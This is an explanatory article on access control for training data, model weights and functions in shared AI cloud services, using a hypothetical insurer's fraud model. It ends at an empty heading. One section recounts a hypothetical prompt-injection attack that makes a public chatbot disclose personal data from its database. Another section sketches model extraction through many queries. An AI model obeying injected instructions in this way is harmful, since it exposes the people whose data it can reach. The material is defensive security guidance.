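# Authorizing access to AI training data, model weights and system functions in shared cloud services

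## What authorization protects in an AI service

Authorization is how a computer system decides whether a person or program may perform a particular action on a resource, such as reading a file or deleting a model. Shared cloud services rely on it to prevent customers from accessing each other's data. AI services also hold model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can usually run the model elsewhere, so a company can lose a product that was very expensive to build through one careless permission.

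Several companies usually run such a service together. Suppose an insurer wants a model that reads incoming claims and flags the ones that look fraudulent. It starts with a general model that another company, the model provider, has trained, and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on the insurer's own past claims. A platform provider hosts the model and runs the fine-tuning. It rents machines and storage from a cloud provider, which also supplies the basic identity system. An application provider builds the program in which the insurer's staff see the results. The insurer is the customer, and its claims files and the model trained on them are now on machines that other companies own and operate. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025), an industry body's catalogue of security requirements, defines the same five roles but calls the platform provider an "orchestrated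 service provider".

### Authentication and authorization

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request. Authorization then determines whether that requester may do what it asked to do. The *Glossary* in the digital identity guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, describes authentication as proof that someone possesses and controls the password, key or similar item tied to an account. It defines authorizing as making "a decision to grant access, typically automated by evaluating a subject's attributes".

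Authentication and authorization fail in different ways. A thief with a claims handler's password passes authentication, and then only authorization limits the damage, by restricting the thief to what that handler is allowed to do. An employee with far too many permissions can do damage without stealing a password, and a stricter login would not prevent it.

Cloud providers check who is making a request before they check whether to allow it. According to its *Policy evaluation logic*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) authenticates the requester, gathers the details of the request, and then compares them with the policies that apply. A few AWS services, including file storage, accept some requests from anonymous users without authenticating them. A company with excellent login security can therefore still leave a folder of training data open to strangers if the folder's policy permits it.

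Many requesters in an AI service are programs. The insurer's fine-tuning job has its own service identity and presents a credential (here a temporary signed token), much as an employee would enter a password.

### The parts of one decision

An authorization decision compares a requester, an action and a resource with a policy. It often also depends on circumstances, such as the time of day or the network address. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) wrote the standard US government account of decisions based on such attributes; simpler systems use only the requester's role. The terms vary between documents. Hu and colleagues call the requester the "subject" and the resource the "object", while Amazon's documentation uses "principal" and "resource".

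The enforcement point then carries out the decision by letting the request through or blocking it. A separate component may make the decision. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) defines a standard format for messages between the two. The enforcement point sends a message naming the subject, the action and the resource, for example that the user Alice wants to read account 123. The reply contains a single true or false value, and if it is false, the enforcement point must block the request. The reply can also include reasons. One of the specification's examples gives a policy number for the administrator and "Insufficient privileges" for the user. If an individual evaluation runs into an error, the answer defaults to false.

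A correct authorization decision doesn't protect data if a request can reach it by a path with no enforcement point. RAND's *Access Controls* adopts recommendations from the software security project OWASP, including checking permissions on every request and making sure the check happens in the right place.

The policies themselves follow a few fixed rules, which AWS (2025) lists for its own system:

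- The system refuses every request by default. The account's root user, who has full access, is the exception.
- A request succeeds only if some policy explicitly allows it.
- An explicit refusal in any policy overrides every permission.

AWS's *Processing the request context* gives an example policy that allows requesters whose department tag is 123 to create one named storage bucket (a container for files). A request to create that bucket matches the policy if the requester has that tag. A request to delete the bucket does not match, and neither does a request to create it from a requester whose department tag is 321 or missing.

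### Two requests from the fine-tuning job

The insurer's job needs a permission set, and AWS's *Create a service role for model customization* gives a template for one. Amazon is both cloud provider and platform provider in that template, but the permissions would look much the same with two companies. They cover three buckets:

| Bucket | List files | Read files | Write files |
|---|---|---|---|
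| Training data | yes | yes | no |
| Validation data | yes | yes | no |
| Output | yes | yes | yes |

The job cannot access any other storage. A second document, the trust policy, names the service that may take on this identity and can require the service to be working for the insurer's own account. Amazon treats this condition as optional, but without it another tenant might get the service to use the insurer's permissions for a job unrelated to the insurer.

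When the job starts, the platform's service requests the identity from the cloud provider. The trust policy names that service and the account matches, so the cloud provider issues a temporary credential. The job presents the credential to the storage service and requests to read a claims file in the training bucket. The storage service, which is the enforcement point here, confirms that the credential is genuine. No policy rule denies the request, and one permits reading from the training bucket, so the storage service releases the file.

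Suppose the same job, with the same credential, tries to write an altered version of that file back to the training bucket. The cause might be a programming mistake or code that an intruder has slipped into the job. Authentication succeeds as before. No policy explicitly forbids the write, but none allows it, so the storage service denies it by default. The service returns an error and the file stays as it was. If the write had succeeded, the next training run would have used a forged claim.

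Whether AWS refuses the request depends on all the policies that apply to it. A bucket can have its own policy, and within a single account AWS generally allows a request if either the bucket's policy or the job's permission set allows it. If the bucket's policy let this job write, the request would succeed even though the job's permission set doesn't include write access. An administrator who reads only the table above could wrongly conclude that the job can't write to the bucket. An explicit denial in either policy would block the request even if the other allowed it.

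Permissions that are too narrow also cause problems. AWS's *How do I resolve errors when I fine-tune models on Amazon Bedrock?* explains that a job stops with an "AccessDenied" message if its role lacks the right storage permissions, and that the remedy is to grant them. The quickest fix is to grant access to every bucket in the account, but this removes the protection without causing any visible failure. The principle of least privilege is meant to prevent this by limiting access to what a task needs, for only as long as the task needs it.

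### What an intruder gains

#### Training data

Someone who can read the insurer's training bucket gets the claims files, including any information about people's injuries and finances. They may also get passwords and other credentials left in the training data, which can open systems unrelated to AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) advise companies to scan training data for credentials and avoid training on them, because the finished model might reveal them to its users.

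Authorization also protects training data from tampering. An intruder who can add or change files can train the model on false information, for instance that claims from a certain repair shop are always honest. Google's *SAIF Risk Map*, a catalogue of AI security risks, lists this as data poisoning, separately from the disclosure of sensitive data.

A claims handler who has no permission to read another branch's files may still be able to learn what they contain by asking a model fine-tuned on them. FINOS's *Preserving Source Data Access Controls in AI Systems*, guidance from a foundation for open-source software in finance, therefore applies least privilege to what users can derive through an AI system as well as to what they can read directly. This is much harder to enforce, because the storage service can check each request for a file but not the model's answers.

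#### Model weights

RAND's report on securing model weights uses "weights" to mean all the parameters that a model learns in training. They are the product of the developer's spending on data, algorithms and computing power, so a thief who takes them benefits from all three without paying for them. The size of the file offers little protection. Google describes a generative model saved to disk as "fairly modest" in size and no major obstacle to someone who has broken into a cloud environment. It also counts outsiders who have taken over an insider's privileged account among the likely thieves.

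Some thieves want to study a model more than use it. SecurityWeek gives the example of a model that detects financial fraud. A criminal who has the weights can work out how the model detects fraud and how to evade it. The insurer faces the same risk. Its fine-tuned model has little resale value compared with the general model it is built on, but it would be valuable to a fraud ring.

An attacker can also approximate a model without access to its weights. The training page *Data exfiltration* describes how someone sends many carefully chosen queries and uses the answers to build a working copy. The attacker may have permission to make each of these queries. Authorization can restrict who queries the model, but a yes-or-no check on each request will not detect that the requests together are being used to copy it.

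#### System functions

A system function is an operation the service can perform, such as training, deploying, querying or deleting a model. People can misuse these functions without copying any files. Someone with permission to query the insurer's model can run it at the insurer's expense, or test invented claims against it until one passes. Someone with permission to deploy models can replace it with one that lets chosen claims through.

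Functions are hard to protect because a user who is denied one may be able to get the same result through another. AWS's *Service roles* warns of a case in which a user, Alice, has no permission to query a certain custom model but can start an evaluation job and give it a role that allows the query. The service then queries the model on her behalf. Each permission check is correct for its own request, but Alice still gets the access that the policy was meant to deny her. The fix is to limit which roles she can give to a job.

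The Cloud Security Alliance considers some functions risky enough that the customer should approve access to them. These include using debugging tools, exporting models that contain customer information, changing models in live use, and distillation, which trains a second model to imitate the first.

#### Theft, disclosure and misuse

These harms differ mainly in what the victim can do afterwards. Once a thief has copied the weights to their own machines, the provider's permission system can no longer control access to them, and cancelling the credential only prevents a second theft. Disclosed data can't be recalled either, but much of the harm falls on the people the data describes, who had no say in how the insurer set its permissions. Misuse of a function lasts only as long as the service carries out the intruder's requests, so revoking the permission stops it, though a deleted model can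 be recovered only if someone kept a copy.

These harms overlap. Someone who misuses the export function steals the weights, and a stolen fine-tuned model may reveal some of the claims files it was trained on. It still helps to ask which of these harms each permission could lead to. Wrongly granting permission to export the model is far harder to undo than wrongly granting permission to query it, though the two might look alike in a list of functions.

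### The Cloud Security Alliance's requirement

The Cloud Security Alliance's "Authorization Mechanisms" control requires organizations to put procedures and technical safeguards in place, and to check how well they work, in order to "verify access to data and system functions is authorized". The control does not mention model weights, but it covers them as data when they are in storage and as part of a system function when someone queries or deploys the model.

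Under the Cloud Security Alliance's guidance, all the companies involved in an AI service should base permission sets on roles, have the owner of a resource approve requests for access to it, review the settings regularly and raise an alert when someone changes a high-risk permission set. Model providers should also make sure that only authorized people and programs can modify, train, manage or deploy a given model, and let the customer approve access to training data where that applies.

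The "Authorization Mechanisms" control in the AI Controls Matrix is now IAM-15 (IAM stands for identity and access management). It was IAM-16 in version 1.0, which appeared in July 2025, and Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* still lists it under that number. Version 1.1 followed in June 2026 and raised the total from 243 controls to 247, as Bregkou (2026) reports in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*. However, the identity section no longer includes the former IAM-12, a control on protecting the integrity of logs, so the number of each later control in that section dropped by one.

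In version 1.1, the old number, IAM-16, refers to a rule about limiting information to those who need to know it. The subject is close enough to authorization that a reader with an older checklist might not notice the mismatch. The Cloud Controls Matrix, the older and more general catalogue on which the AI version builds, contains the same sentence on authorization, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense lists it there as IAM-16, so the title is a safer guide than the number.

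## Dividing responsibility between cloud provider, model provider and customer

The insurer knows who should read the claims files, including when a claims handler changes branch or a contractor's project ends, but the cloud provider runs the storage that holds them. The storage service allows or refuses each request based only on the policies people have written and the credential that comes with the request. If the insurer forgets to remove an old permission, the service continues to allow requests that rely on it, and the cloud provider sees nothing wrong.

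NIST describes the same split in a working document on cloud computing. The cloud provider operates the authorization mechanism, and an administrator at the customer adds, changes and deletes the policies. The Cloud Security Alliance adds that the provider must also set access rules for its own organization. The provider's engineers maintain the machines and may be able to bypass a customer's policies and reach its files.

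Each company also controls only the access checks in its own layer. When a claims handler opens a flagged claim, the application checks whether that employee may see it. The application then queries the model, and the platform checks whether the application may do so. When the platform loads the model's weights, the cloud provider's storage service checks the platform's service identity. The storage service may have no record of the claims handler, so it can't catch a mistake in the application's check. The application also can't stop someone who uses a stolen credential to access the storage service directly.

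The Cloud Security Alliance concludes in its general cloud security guidance that neither the provider nor the customer can manage access alone. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense reads the authorization control in the older Cloud Controls Matrix as requiring the provider and the customer each to enforce it independently. The insurer therefore still has to check its own permission sets, even if the cloud provider's controls are excellent.

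### How the division changes with the type of service

Cloud companies usually sell three types of service. With rented machines ("infrastructure as a service"), the customer installs and runs its own software. With a managed platform ("platform as a service"), the provider runs the models and the customer builds on them. With a finished application ("software as a service"), the customer's staff log in and use the product. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS, sets out who does what in each type. The main tasks in CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) fall out as follows:

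| Task | Rented machines | Managed platform | Finished application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the machines, storage and network | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Run the software that serves the model | Customer | Provider | Provider |
| Choose the model | Customer | Customer | Provider, unless it offers a choice |
| Design the application | Customer | Customer | Provider |
| Classify the data and set usage policy | Customer | Customer | Customer |

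On rented machines, the insurer would decide who can log in to the machine that holds the weights. On a managed platform, the operator makes that decision, but the insurer still has to define the permissions for its fine-tuning job. In a finished application, the insurer may control little more than which employees have accounts and what role each account has.

Microsoft recommends that organizations start with finished applications, and that only those with deep expertise in data science and security build custom models. This advice suits Microsoft, which sells such applications, but it is also reasonable because a company that sets fewer permissions will make fewer mistakes with them. However, the insurer can no longer see how the remaining permissions are set. The risks CoSAI lists for finished applications include limited visibility into the model and its training data, and dependence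 on the provider's safety systems.

The last row of the table is the same for all three types, because only the customer knows which of its people need which data. But it can act on that knowledge only if the provider offers a suitable setting. If the claims application has just two roles, "administrator" and "user", the insurer can't limit a claims handler to one branch's files, however carefully it manages the accounts. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) advises platform providers to offer permissions that customers can adjust and interfaces that distinguish between individual resources and between reading, writing and updating.

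CoSAI expects most companies to combine several types of service and advises them to work out the division of responsibility for each component. The insurer combines a managed platform for the model with a finished application for its claims staff. The platform provider rents its machines from the cloud provider, so it is both a provider to the insurer and a customer itself. A contract that assigns a duty to "the customer" is ambiguous in such a chain unless it names the company.

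### Three published divisions

Microsoft divides an AI service into three layers. The platform layer runs the model and makes it available to other programs, the application layer is the product that people use, and the usage layer covers how they use it. Microsoft includes protecting the model's infrastructure, training data and weights in the platform layer, and discusses identity and access controls for users in the usage layer. It writes that responsibility for security generally lies with "whoever performs the tasks".

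That rule is easy to apply when there are two companies, and Microsoft describes only two, the customer and an AI provider. In the insurer's service, the "AI provider" could be any of four companies. The insurer can still apply the rule if it can find out which of them performs a given task, but a customer often can't see that from outside.

The AI Controls Matrix has a separate role for each of the five companies in the insurer's service. The spreadsheet in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) classifies each control by, among other things, whom it applies to and who owns it. According to *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* (Catteddu, 2025), this part of the spreadsheet shows how the four kinds of provider share responsibility. The equivalent column in the older Cloud Controls Matrix has three possible values. According to the forum thread *Question* (Johnson, 2024),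 "Shared" means that a control applies to both the cloud provider and the customer, "CSP-owned" means that it applies only to the provider, and "CSC-owned" means that it applies only to the customer.

A label such as "Shared" doesn't tell either company which part of the work is its own. For that, the Cloud Security Alliance publishes separate guidelines for each role. Under the authorization control, these add specific duties to the general ones that all the companies share:

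- Model providers should control access separately to training data, to the settings and data of experiments, and to the automated pipelines that build and release software.
- Platform providers should restrict who can change a tenant's computing resources, network and access settings.
- Customers should configure access by role, require approval for changes to it and review it regularly for least privilege, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*.

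CoSAI's five layers are business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. For the main components in these layers, CoSAI's chart marks each party as accountable, responsible, supporting or not involved. In such charts, the responsible party does the work and the accountable party answers for the result. CoSAI's central principle is that each component should have exactly one accountable party. It argues that the existing three-layer models do not address the governance of training data and leave unclear who must comply with regulations. It also notes that AWS had not published a shared responsibility model for AI by May 2026.

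### The model provider's part in access control

CoSAI and the Matrix appear to contradict each other about model providers. In CoSAI's row for identity and access management, the customer is accountable, the cloud or platform provider is responsible, and the model provider is "Not Involved". The Matrix assigns model providers access-control duties over models, training data and pipelines.

Much of the conflict comes from a difference in scope. CoSAI places this row in its information layer, which concerns how end users consume AI capabilities. The entry makes sense there because the company that trained the general model has no reason to know which of the insurer's employees handle claims. The Matrix's duties mostly concern the model provider's own systems, where its researchers work and its training jobs run. CoSAI covers those systems in a separate part of its framework, where it expects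 model providers to secure their training infrastructure, track data from its source to the finished model, and sign models cryptographically so that others can detect tampering.

CoSAI's table has no row for authorization inside the model provider. A company using it as a checklist could conclude that its model provider needs no access controls, even though one carelessly granted permission there could expose the general model that every customer depends on.

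The entry is also wrong for a model provider that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers, because the provider then stores the claims files. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's need-to-know control, the provider should let the data's owner authorize which roles can access a model trained on that data, which involves the provider in access management. The Matrix is the better guide for protecting weights and training data, and CoSAI's row is best read as covering user accounts.

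### One accountable party

The Matrix assigns duties to every company but doesn't specify who is responsible for the result when those duties overlap. The guidelines for model providers and platform providers both call, "when applicable", for a process through which the customer approves access to its sensitive material. If one company supplied the general model and another runs the fine-tuning, each could assume the other has built that process.

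CoSAI's principle of a single accountable party addresses this problem, and its component tables follow the principle, with one accountable party listed in each of their 17 rows. Other parts of the framework are less consistent. For example, a table of the evidence that companies should keep lists two accountable parties for three of the five layers. Each layer contains several components, so the two parties may be accountable for different ones without breaking the rule, but readers have to work out the split themselves.

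CoSAI's summary table of operating models is harder to defend. Each layer has a row for the customer and a row for the provider. For the application layer on rented machines, the customer's entry is "Customer-owned", which the legend defines as full accountability with no default controls from the provider. The provider's entry is "Provider-managed", which the legend defines as the provider owning and operating the layer. These two entries contradict each other. The provider's entry is also the same for every layer and every type of service, so the provider rows don't show how the division of responsibility changes.

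CoSAI probably means the provider manages whatever part of the layer it supplies. Its more detailed lists support this reading. On rented machines, for example, the provider supplies only the infrastructure's identity system and control plane (the functions for managing the machines) in the application layer. The detailed lists are a better basis for a contract than the summary table.

To compare the three divisions, suppose an engineer at the platform provider copies the insurer's fine-tuned weights. Under Microsoft's rule, the platform provider is responsible because it is the party that stores and runs the model. The Matrix also points to the platform provider, since it requires platform providers to have strong policies for the credentials that give access to model storage and fine-tuning pipelines.

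Under CoSAI the answer depends on which row the event belongs to:

| CoSAI component | Accountable party |
|---|---|
| Identity and access management | Customer |
| Model fine-tuning and customization | Model provider |
| AI compute infrastructure | Cloud or platform provider |

The principle prevents overlap within a row but doesn't determine which row covers a theft. The table also puts the cloud provider and the platform provider in one column, although they are different companies in the insurer's service.

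Holding the platform provider accountable makes the most sense, since it employs the engineer and can withdraw the permission. There is also a case for holding the insurer accountable, because it chose the platform and could have asked how the provider restricts its staff. But the insurer can't see or change those permissions, so making it accountable achieves little unless its contract gives it a right to the evidence.

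### A chatbot that exposes personal data

CoSAI illustrates its framework with a hypothetical chatbot that a company offers to the public and connects to a database. An attacker uses prompt injection, which means supplying text that causes a model to act against its operator's instructions. The attack gets past the chatbot's safeguards, and the chatbot discloses personal data from the database. CoSAI divides accountability among four parties:

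- The model provider answers for the general model's susceptibility to prompt injection and for documenting its known weaknesses.
- The cloud or platform provider answers for protections in the infrastructure, such as keeping tenants' processes separate, which limit how far the damage spreads.
- The application provider answers for safeguards in the application, for checking input and for restricting the data that the chatbot can reach.
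- The company that deployed the chatbot answers for classifying the data, for defining what the chatbot could access and for having a procedure for incidents.

Without such a division, CoSAI expects the model provider to blame the configuration, the cloud provider to blame its tenant, and the application team to blame the model's limits.

These protections differ in strength. A model provider can make prompt injection less likely to succeed, but it can't guarantee that every attack will fail. Separating tenants keeps the attacker out of other companies' databases but not out of this one, which the chatbot is supposed to use. Only the restriction on data access would have prevented the disclosure whatever the model did. If the chatbot's service identity had no permission to read the personal data, the database would have rejected the request.

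The application provider can write that restriction only after the deploying company decides which data is personal and which personal data the chatbot needs. If the company never decided this, the application provider probably gave the chatbot access to the whole database so that it would work. In that case, the failure began with the deploying company, although the faulty permission was in the application provider's layer.

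CoSAI also divides responsibility for the text that reaches the model. An attacker can put the injected instructions in a message to the chatbot or in a document that the chatbot later retrieves. CoSAI makes the customer accountable for users' messages in all three types of service. For retrieved documents, it makes the customer accountable on rented machines and the application provider accountable in a finished application. On a managed platform, which the insurer uses for its model, CoSAI lists accountability for retrieved documents as "Shared", which departs from its own principle.

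The example also leaves largely open who should handle each part of the response to the incident. CoSAI provides a prompt that a company can use to ask an AI model who is responsible for detection, containment, removing the threat and drawing lessons afterwards in this case, but CoSAI doesn't answer the question itself. A company that waits until data has leaked to settle these roles will lose time while the attacker still has access.

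### Responsibilities in the insurer's service

The table below applies these divisions to the insurer. It lists the company that should make each decision separately from the company whose systems or staff carry it out, because most of the gaps arise where the two differ.

| Decision | Who should decide | Who carries it out | Gap for a contract to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which employees can see flagged claims | Insurer | Application provider | How soon someone who leaves loses access |
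| Which programs can read or change the training files | Insurer | Cloud provider | None, if the insurer controls the storage account |
| Which platform engineers can open the claims files | Insurer | Platform provider | Who runs the approval process, and what record the insurer receives |
| Who can copy the general model's weights | Model provider | Platform provider | None for the insurer; the model provider needs terms with the platform |
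| Who can export the fine-tuned model | Insurer and model provider | Platform provider | Whose approval the platform must have |
| Who can replace the model in live use | Insurer | Platform provider | Whether the platform can make changes without asking |
| Which cloud engineers can reach the machines | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | How the insurer gets assurances from a company it may have no contract with |
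| Who leads the response to a suspected theft | Not settled | Each company in its own layer | Who leads, who must report to whom, and how quickly |

Authorizing an export of the fine-tuned model is difficult because the insurer and the model provider both have a legitimate interest in it. The model was fine-tuned on the insurer's claims and may reveal some of them. Its weights also derive from the general model, so an export could hand over much of the model provider's product. Under the Matrix, the owner of training data should be able to authorize who can access the resulting model, which supports the insurer's position, but there is no rule for when the two owners disagree. The contract could require both approvals or prohibit exports. If it does neither, the platform provider will have to decide whether to allow an export when a request arrives.

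If the platform provider rents the storage in its own name, the insurer may have no contract with the cloud provider and no right to see that provider's records. The insurer then depends on the platform provider's promises about access by the cloud provider's engineers. The platform provider can safely promise only what its own contract with the cloud provider guarantees, so a term about this access is useful only if it appears in both that contract and the insurer's contract with the platform provider.

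The insurer can find many of these gaps before it signs a contract. CoSAI advises companies to compare existing contracts with the intended division of responsibility during a 30-day assessment and to update them the following month. The Matrix comes with a questionnaire for assessing suppliers, which Bregkou reports has 320 questions in version 1.1. Suppliers answer it themselves, so an audit is needed to check their answers.

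Contracts also have to settle who pays. CoSAI leaves it to regulation, contracts and company policies to determine penalties, liability and the duty to repair damage. People outside the arrangement are unlikely to care how the companies divided the work. CoSAI cites a case in which a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for a chatbot answer that contradicted its policy on bereavement fares, and ordered it to pay the passenger $812.02. That case concerned a false answer, not a leak, but policyholders whose claims became public would probably also turn first to the insurer. Whether the insurer could recover the cost from its suppliers would depend largely on its contracts.

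### Legal duties of model developers

The largest AI developers also have legal duties to secure their weights. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable and widely used ones, to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets out one way to meet this duty. Companies that choose to sign it must decide which attackers their security should withstand, including insiders, and put matching protections in place. For unreleased weights, these include a register of all devices and locations that store them, controls on access to those devices, and encryption in storage and in transit.

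California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main security provision covers those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't prescribe particular controls, so it is less specific than the EU code about how to protect weights.

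The developer keeps both duties when a cloud provider holds the weights, because the AI Act and SB 53 assign them to the company that develops or provides the model and don't transfer them to a company that merely stores it. The cloud provider may have separate obligations under general cybersecurity law. To meet its duties, the developer needs contractual rights over matters it can't control directly, such as which of the cloud provider's engineers can access the machines.

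These rules give the insurer little direct help because they are written for developers of very large models and will rarely protect a fraud detector that an insurer has fine-tuned. Data protection law applies to the personal information in the claims files, and possibly to a model that reveals it. To protect the rest of the model's value, the insurer has to rely mainly on its contracts and on general law against theft and misuse of trade secrets.

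## Defining who may do what

Once the contracts settle who decides on access, the insurer has to turn its own decisions into permission sets. It should do this before the first training run, because removing access people already rely on is much harder than not granting it.

### Designing the permissions

The insurer starts by listing what needs protection: the claims files, the fine-tuned weights, the settings of training runs, and the functions that act on them. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Bedrock* already lists the functions for customers of Bedrock, AWS's service for hosting and fine-tuning models. They include separate actions for starting a fine-tuning job, copying a model, deploying a custom model and updating a guardrail, which is a filter on a model's inputs and outputs. Some actions are easy to overlook, such as deleting the logging configuration for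 model queries. This takes no data, but it may leave the insurer with no record of what an intruder asked the model.

The insurer also needs a list of everyone and everything that can make requests. The Cloud Security Alliance includes staff, service identities, API keys and AI identities in this list, along with indirect routes to access such as groups inside other groups. An analyst who has not been given permission to read claims may still be able to read them because her team's group belongs to a larger group that has permission.

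Next, each resource needs an owner who decides on access requests. The head of claims is a better owner for the claims files than the storage administrator, who can grant access but can't judge whether a contractor needs to see injury records. Service identities need owners too, because otherwise nobody may notice that one still works long after its project has ended.

The insurer then groups actions into permission sets that each match a task. Companies often make these sets too broad. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) describes a task-management program made up of five small functions that share one database table. Its developers gave all five the same six permissions, although each needed only one. An intruder who took over the function that lists tasks could also have deleted them.

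Yeboah-Duako and Datta compared the code of 789 applications on AWS with the permissions their developers had written. They found excess permissions in 47.7% of the applications. On average, an application had 418.75 permissions and needed 1.55. Wildcards, which grant every action or resource that matches a pattern, account for much of this gap, since a single wildcard for Amazon's storage service grants 106 actions. More than half of the applications had no excess permissions, so the average is a poor guide to a typical one. The sample came from public code repositories, and companies' private systems may have more or fewer excess permissions.

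The fourth step is to set a procedure for requesting and approving access. The Cloud Security Alliance advises that no single person should request, approve and apply the same privilege. Microsoft recommends that both the requester's manager and the data owner approve each request. The manager knows whether the work requires the access, and the data owner knows whether the data may be used for that work.

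Finally, each permission needs an expiry date or a review date. The Cloud Security Alliance requires a review at least once a year and suggests quarterly reviews as an example. It also advises model providers to put a time limit on access to training data. For staff, expiry is safer than review because a forgotten permission ends on its own. For a service identity, a fixed expiry date could stop a training run halfway through. It is better to issue a temporary credential for each run and have the identity's owner regularly confirm that its permissions are still necessary.

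### Roles, attributes and relationships

With role-based permissions, the insurer defines a role such as "data scientist", attaches a permission set to it and assigns people to it. AWS's *Authentication and Authorization* describes such permissions as straightforward to manage and audit. An auditor needs to know only who has each role and what the role allows. The main weakness is that roles multiply as an organization expands, which *Machine Learning in Access Control* (2022) calls "role explosion".

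Suppose the insurer has five jobs (data scientist, data engineer, release reviewer, operations engineer and auditor) and three projects (fraud detection, pricing and customer letters). Each project has four environments, which are separate copies of the system for development, testing, final checks and live use. If each role covers one job in one project and one environment, the insurer needs 5 × 3 × 4 = 60 roles.

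Attribute-based permissions can replace these roles with five rules, one for each job. The rule for data scientists might allow them to start a training run if their project and environment match the resource's. The other four rules use these two attributes in the same way. Adding a fourth project would require 20 more roles with the role-based approach, but no new rules with the attribute-based one.

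The saving is smaller than it looks from these numbers, because someone still has to record the right project and environment for every person and resource. Two attributes may also be too few. For example, a data scientist might work on fraud detection in live use but on pricing only in development. If her record lists both projects and both environments, the rule also lets her into the live pricing system. To prevent this, the insurer would have to record which environment goes with which project, as the 60 roles already do.

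Attributes also become security settings, because anyone who can change the project tag on a training bucket can change who has access to it. Tagging is a separate action in Bedrock, so the insurer can let people manage models without letting them change tags.

Some platforms avoid many duplicate roles without attributes. Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI applications, lets customers assign the same role at different scopes, such as a single project. The insurer could define five roles and assign each one where it applies. It would still have to manage every assignment, but it wouldn't have to keep 60 definitions consistent.

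Rules with many conditions are also hard to check. *Expressiveness and Convertibility of Rule-Based Access Control Policies* (Masoumzadeh, Narendran and Iyer, 2026) represents a policy as the set of situations in which it allows a request. Each condition is either true or false, so *n* conditions produce 2ⁿ situations. Suppose the insurer allows fraud project members and auditors to access a file unless it is under a legal hold. These three conditions produce eight situations, and the policy allows access in the three where there is no hold and the requester is a project member, an auditor or both. An administrator can check eight situations by hand, but ten conditions would produce 1,024. Masoumzadeh and colleagues warn that extra features in a permission system complicate policies and make mistakes more likely.

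Relationship-based permissions depend on how particular people and resources are connected. *Identity and Access Management for the Computing Continuum* (2025) describes one such system, based on Google's Zanzibar, in which administrators write each connection as a subject, a relation and an object. The insurer might record that Dana works at the northern branch and that the northern branch holds claim 4471. A rule that lets staff read their own branch's claims then gives Dana access to that claim. If she moves to another branch, the insurer can update her access to thousands of claims by changing one record. But if someone records the wrong branch for a whole group of staff, they can all read the wrong claims.

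OWASP, as cited by RAND, recommends attributes and relationships over roles "where appropriate", whereas the Cloud Security Alliance starts from roles. The insurer can use all three. Roles suit functions that few people perform, such as deploying a model. Attributes can separate projects and environments. Relationships work best for individual claims, where access depends on which branch is handling the case.

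### A permission table for the insurer

The following table covers the fraud project's staff and two of its service identities. "Exporting" means copying the weights out of the platform.

| Action | Data scientist | Release reviewer | Claims supervisor | Fine-tuning job | Deployment service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read training data | With the data owner's approval, for a limited time | No | No | During a run | No |
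| Change a training run | Runs in own project | No | No | No | No |
| Export weights | No | No | No | No | No |
| Deploy a model | Can request it | Approves or rejects | No | No | Approved versions only |
| Alter a model's output | No | No | Yes, with a record | No | No |

Nobody has standing permission to export weights. If the insurer has a good reason to move the model, such as a change of platform, the insurer and the model provider can approve a temporary permission for one export. The deployment service needs to read the weights to load the model, so a thief who took over the service's identity might be able to copy them.

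The fine-tuning job can't change its own settings. If it could, code that an intruder slipped into the job might direct it to different data. Data scientists can read the claims files but can't copy the finished weights, so a thief who steals a data scientist's password can't use it to take both. The Cloud Security Alliance advises model providers to separate these two kinds of access.

The last row covers changes to individual results, for example when a supervisor changes a claim from "suspicious" to "clear" after speaking to the policyholder. A dishonest supervisor could use this permission to help a fraud ring without access to the model. The Cloud Security Alliance advises companies to reserve such changes for a specific role, log them, and have different people make, authorize and review them. It also advises providers to tell users when an output has changed. Updating a guardrail can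 affect the results for every claim, so the insurer should require the same approval for it as for a new model.

### Separating training from release

The person who trains a model should not be the only one to approve its release, even if that person is honest and skilled. The data scientist who trained the model has probably also chosen the tests, and may have adjusted the model until it passed them. A data scientist who overlooked a mistake in the claims files during training may make the same assumption during testing and miss it again. A reviewer who tests the model on claims that the data scientist didn't select is more likely to find it.

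Separation also protects against deliberate harm. A data scientist working with a fraud ring, or a thief who had stolen the data scientist's credential, could train the model to ignore claims from one repair shop and deploy it without anyone else looking at it. If deployment requires a second person's approval, the attacker must also deceive or recruit that person, or bypass the approval.

The Cloud Security Alliance tells model providers not to let one person train, validate and deploy a model without independent oversight. For production pipelines that handle sensitive or regulated data, it wants two people to control each change.

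The reviewer's approval must apply to one exact version of the model. If the reviewer approves only "the new fraud model", the data scientist can replace the file afterwards. The deployment service should compare the model's unique identifier, ideally one computed from the file's contents, with the one the reviewer approved. The reviewer also needs the time and skill to run proper tests. Even then, a model that misbehaves only for one repair shop may pass, because a few wrong answers may barely lower its overall accuracy score.

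Role assignments can undo the separation. In Microsoft's sample arrangement for Foundry, managers can deploy models but can't build in projects, yet they can assign themselves the role that allows building. The insurer should give the power to assign roles to someone who neither trains nor approves models, and raise an alert when anyone receives both roles.

A small team may not have a second qualified person, and an urgent fix may not be able to wait for review. Microsoft's "break-glass" procedure for emergencies gives someone exceptional access, and others later examine how they used it. This is reasonable for restoring a previously approved model, but a newly trained model should still go through review.

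### How a cloud system reaches a decision

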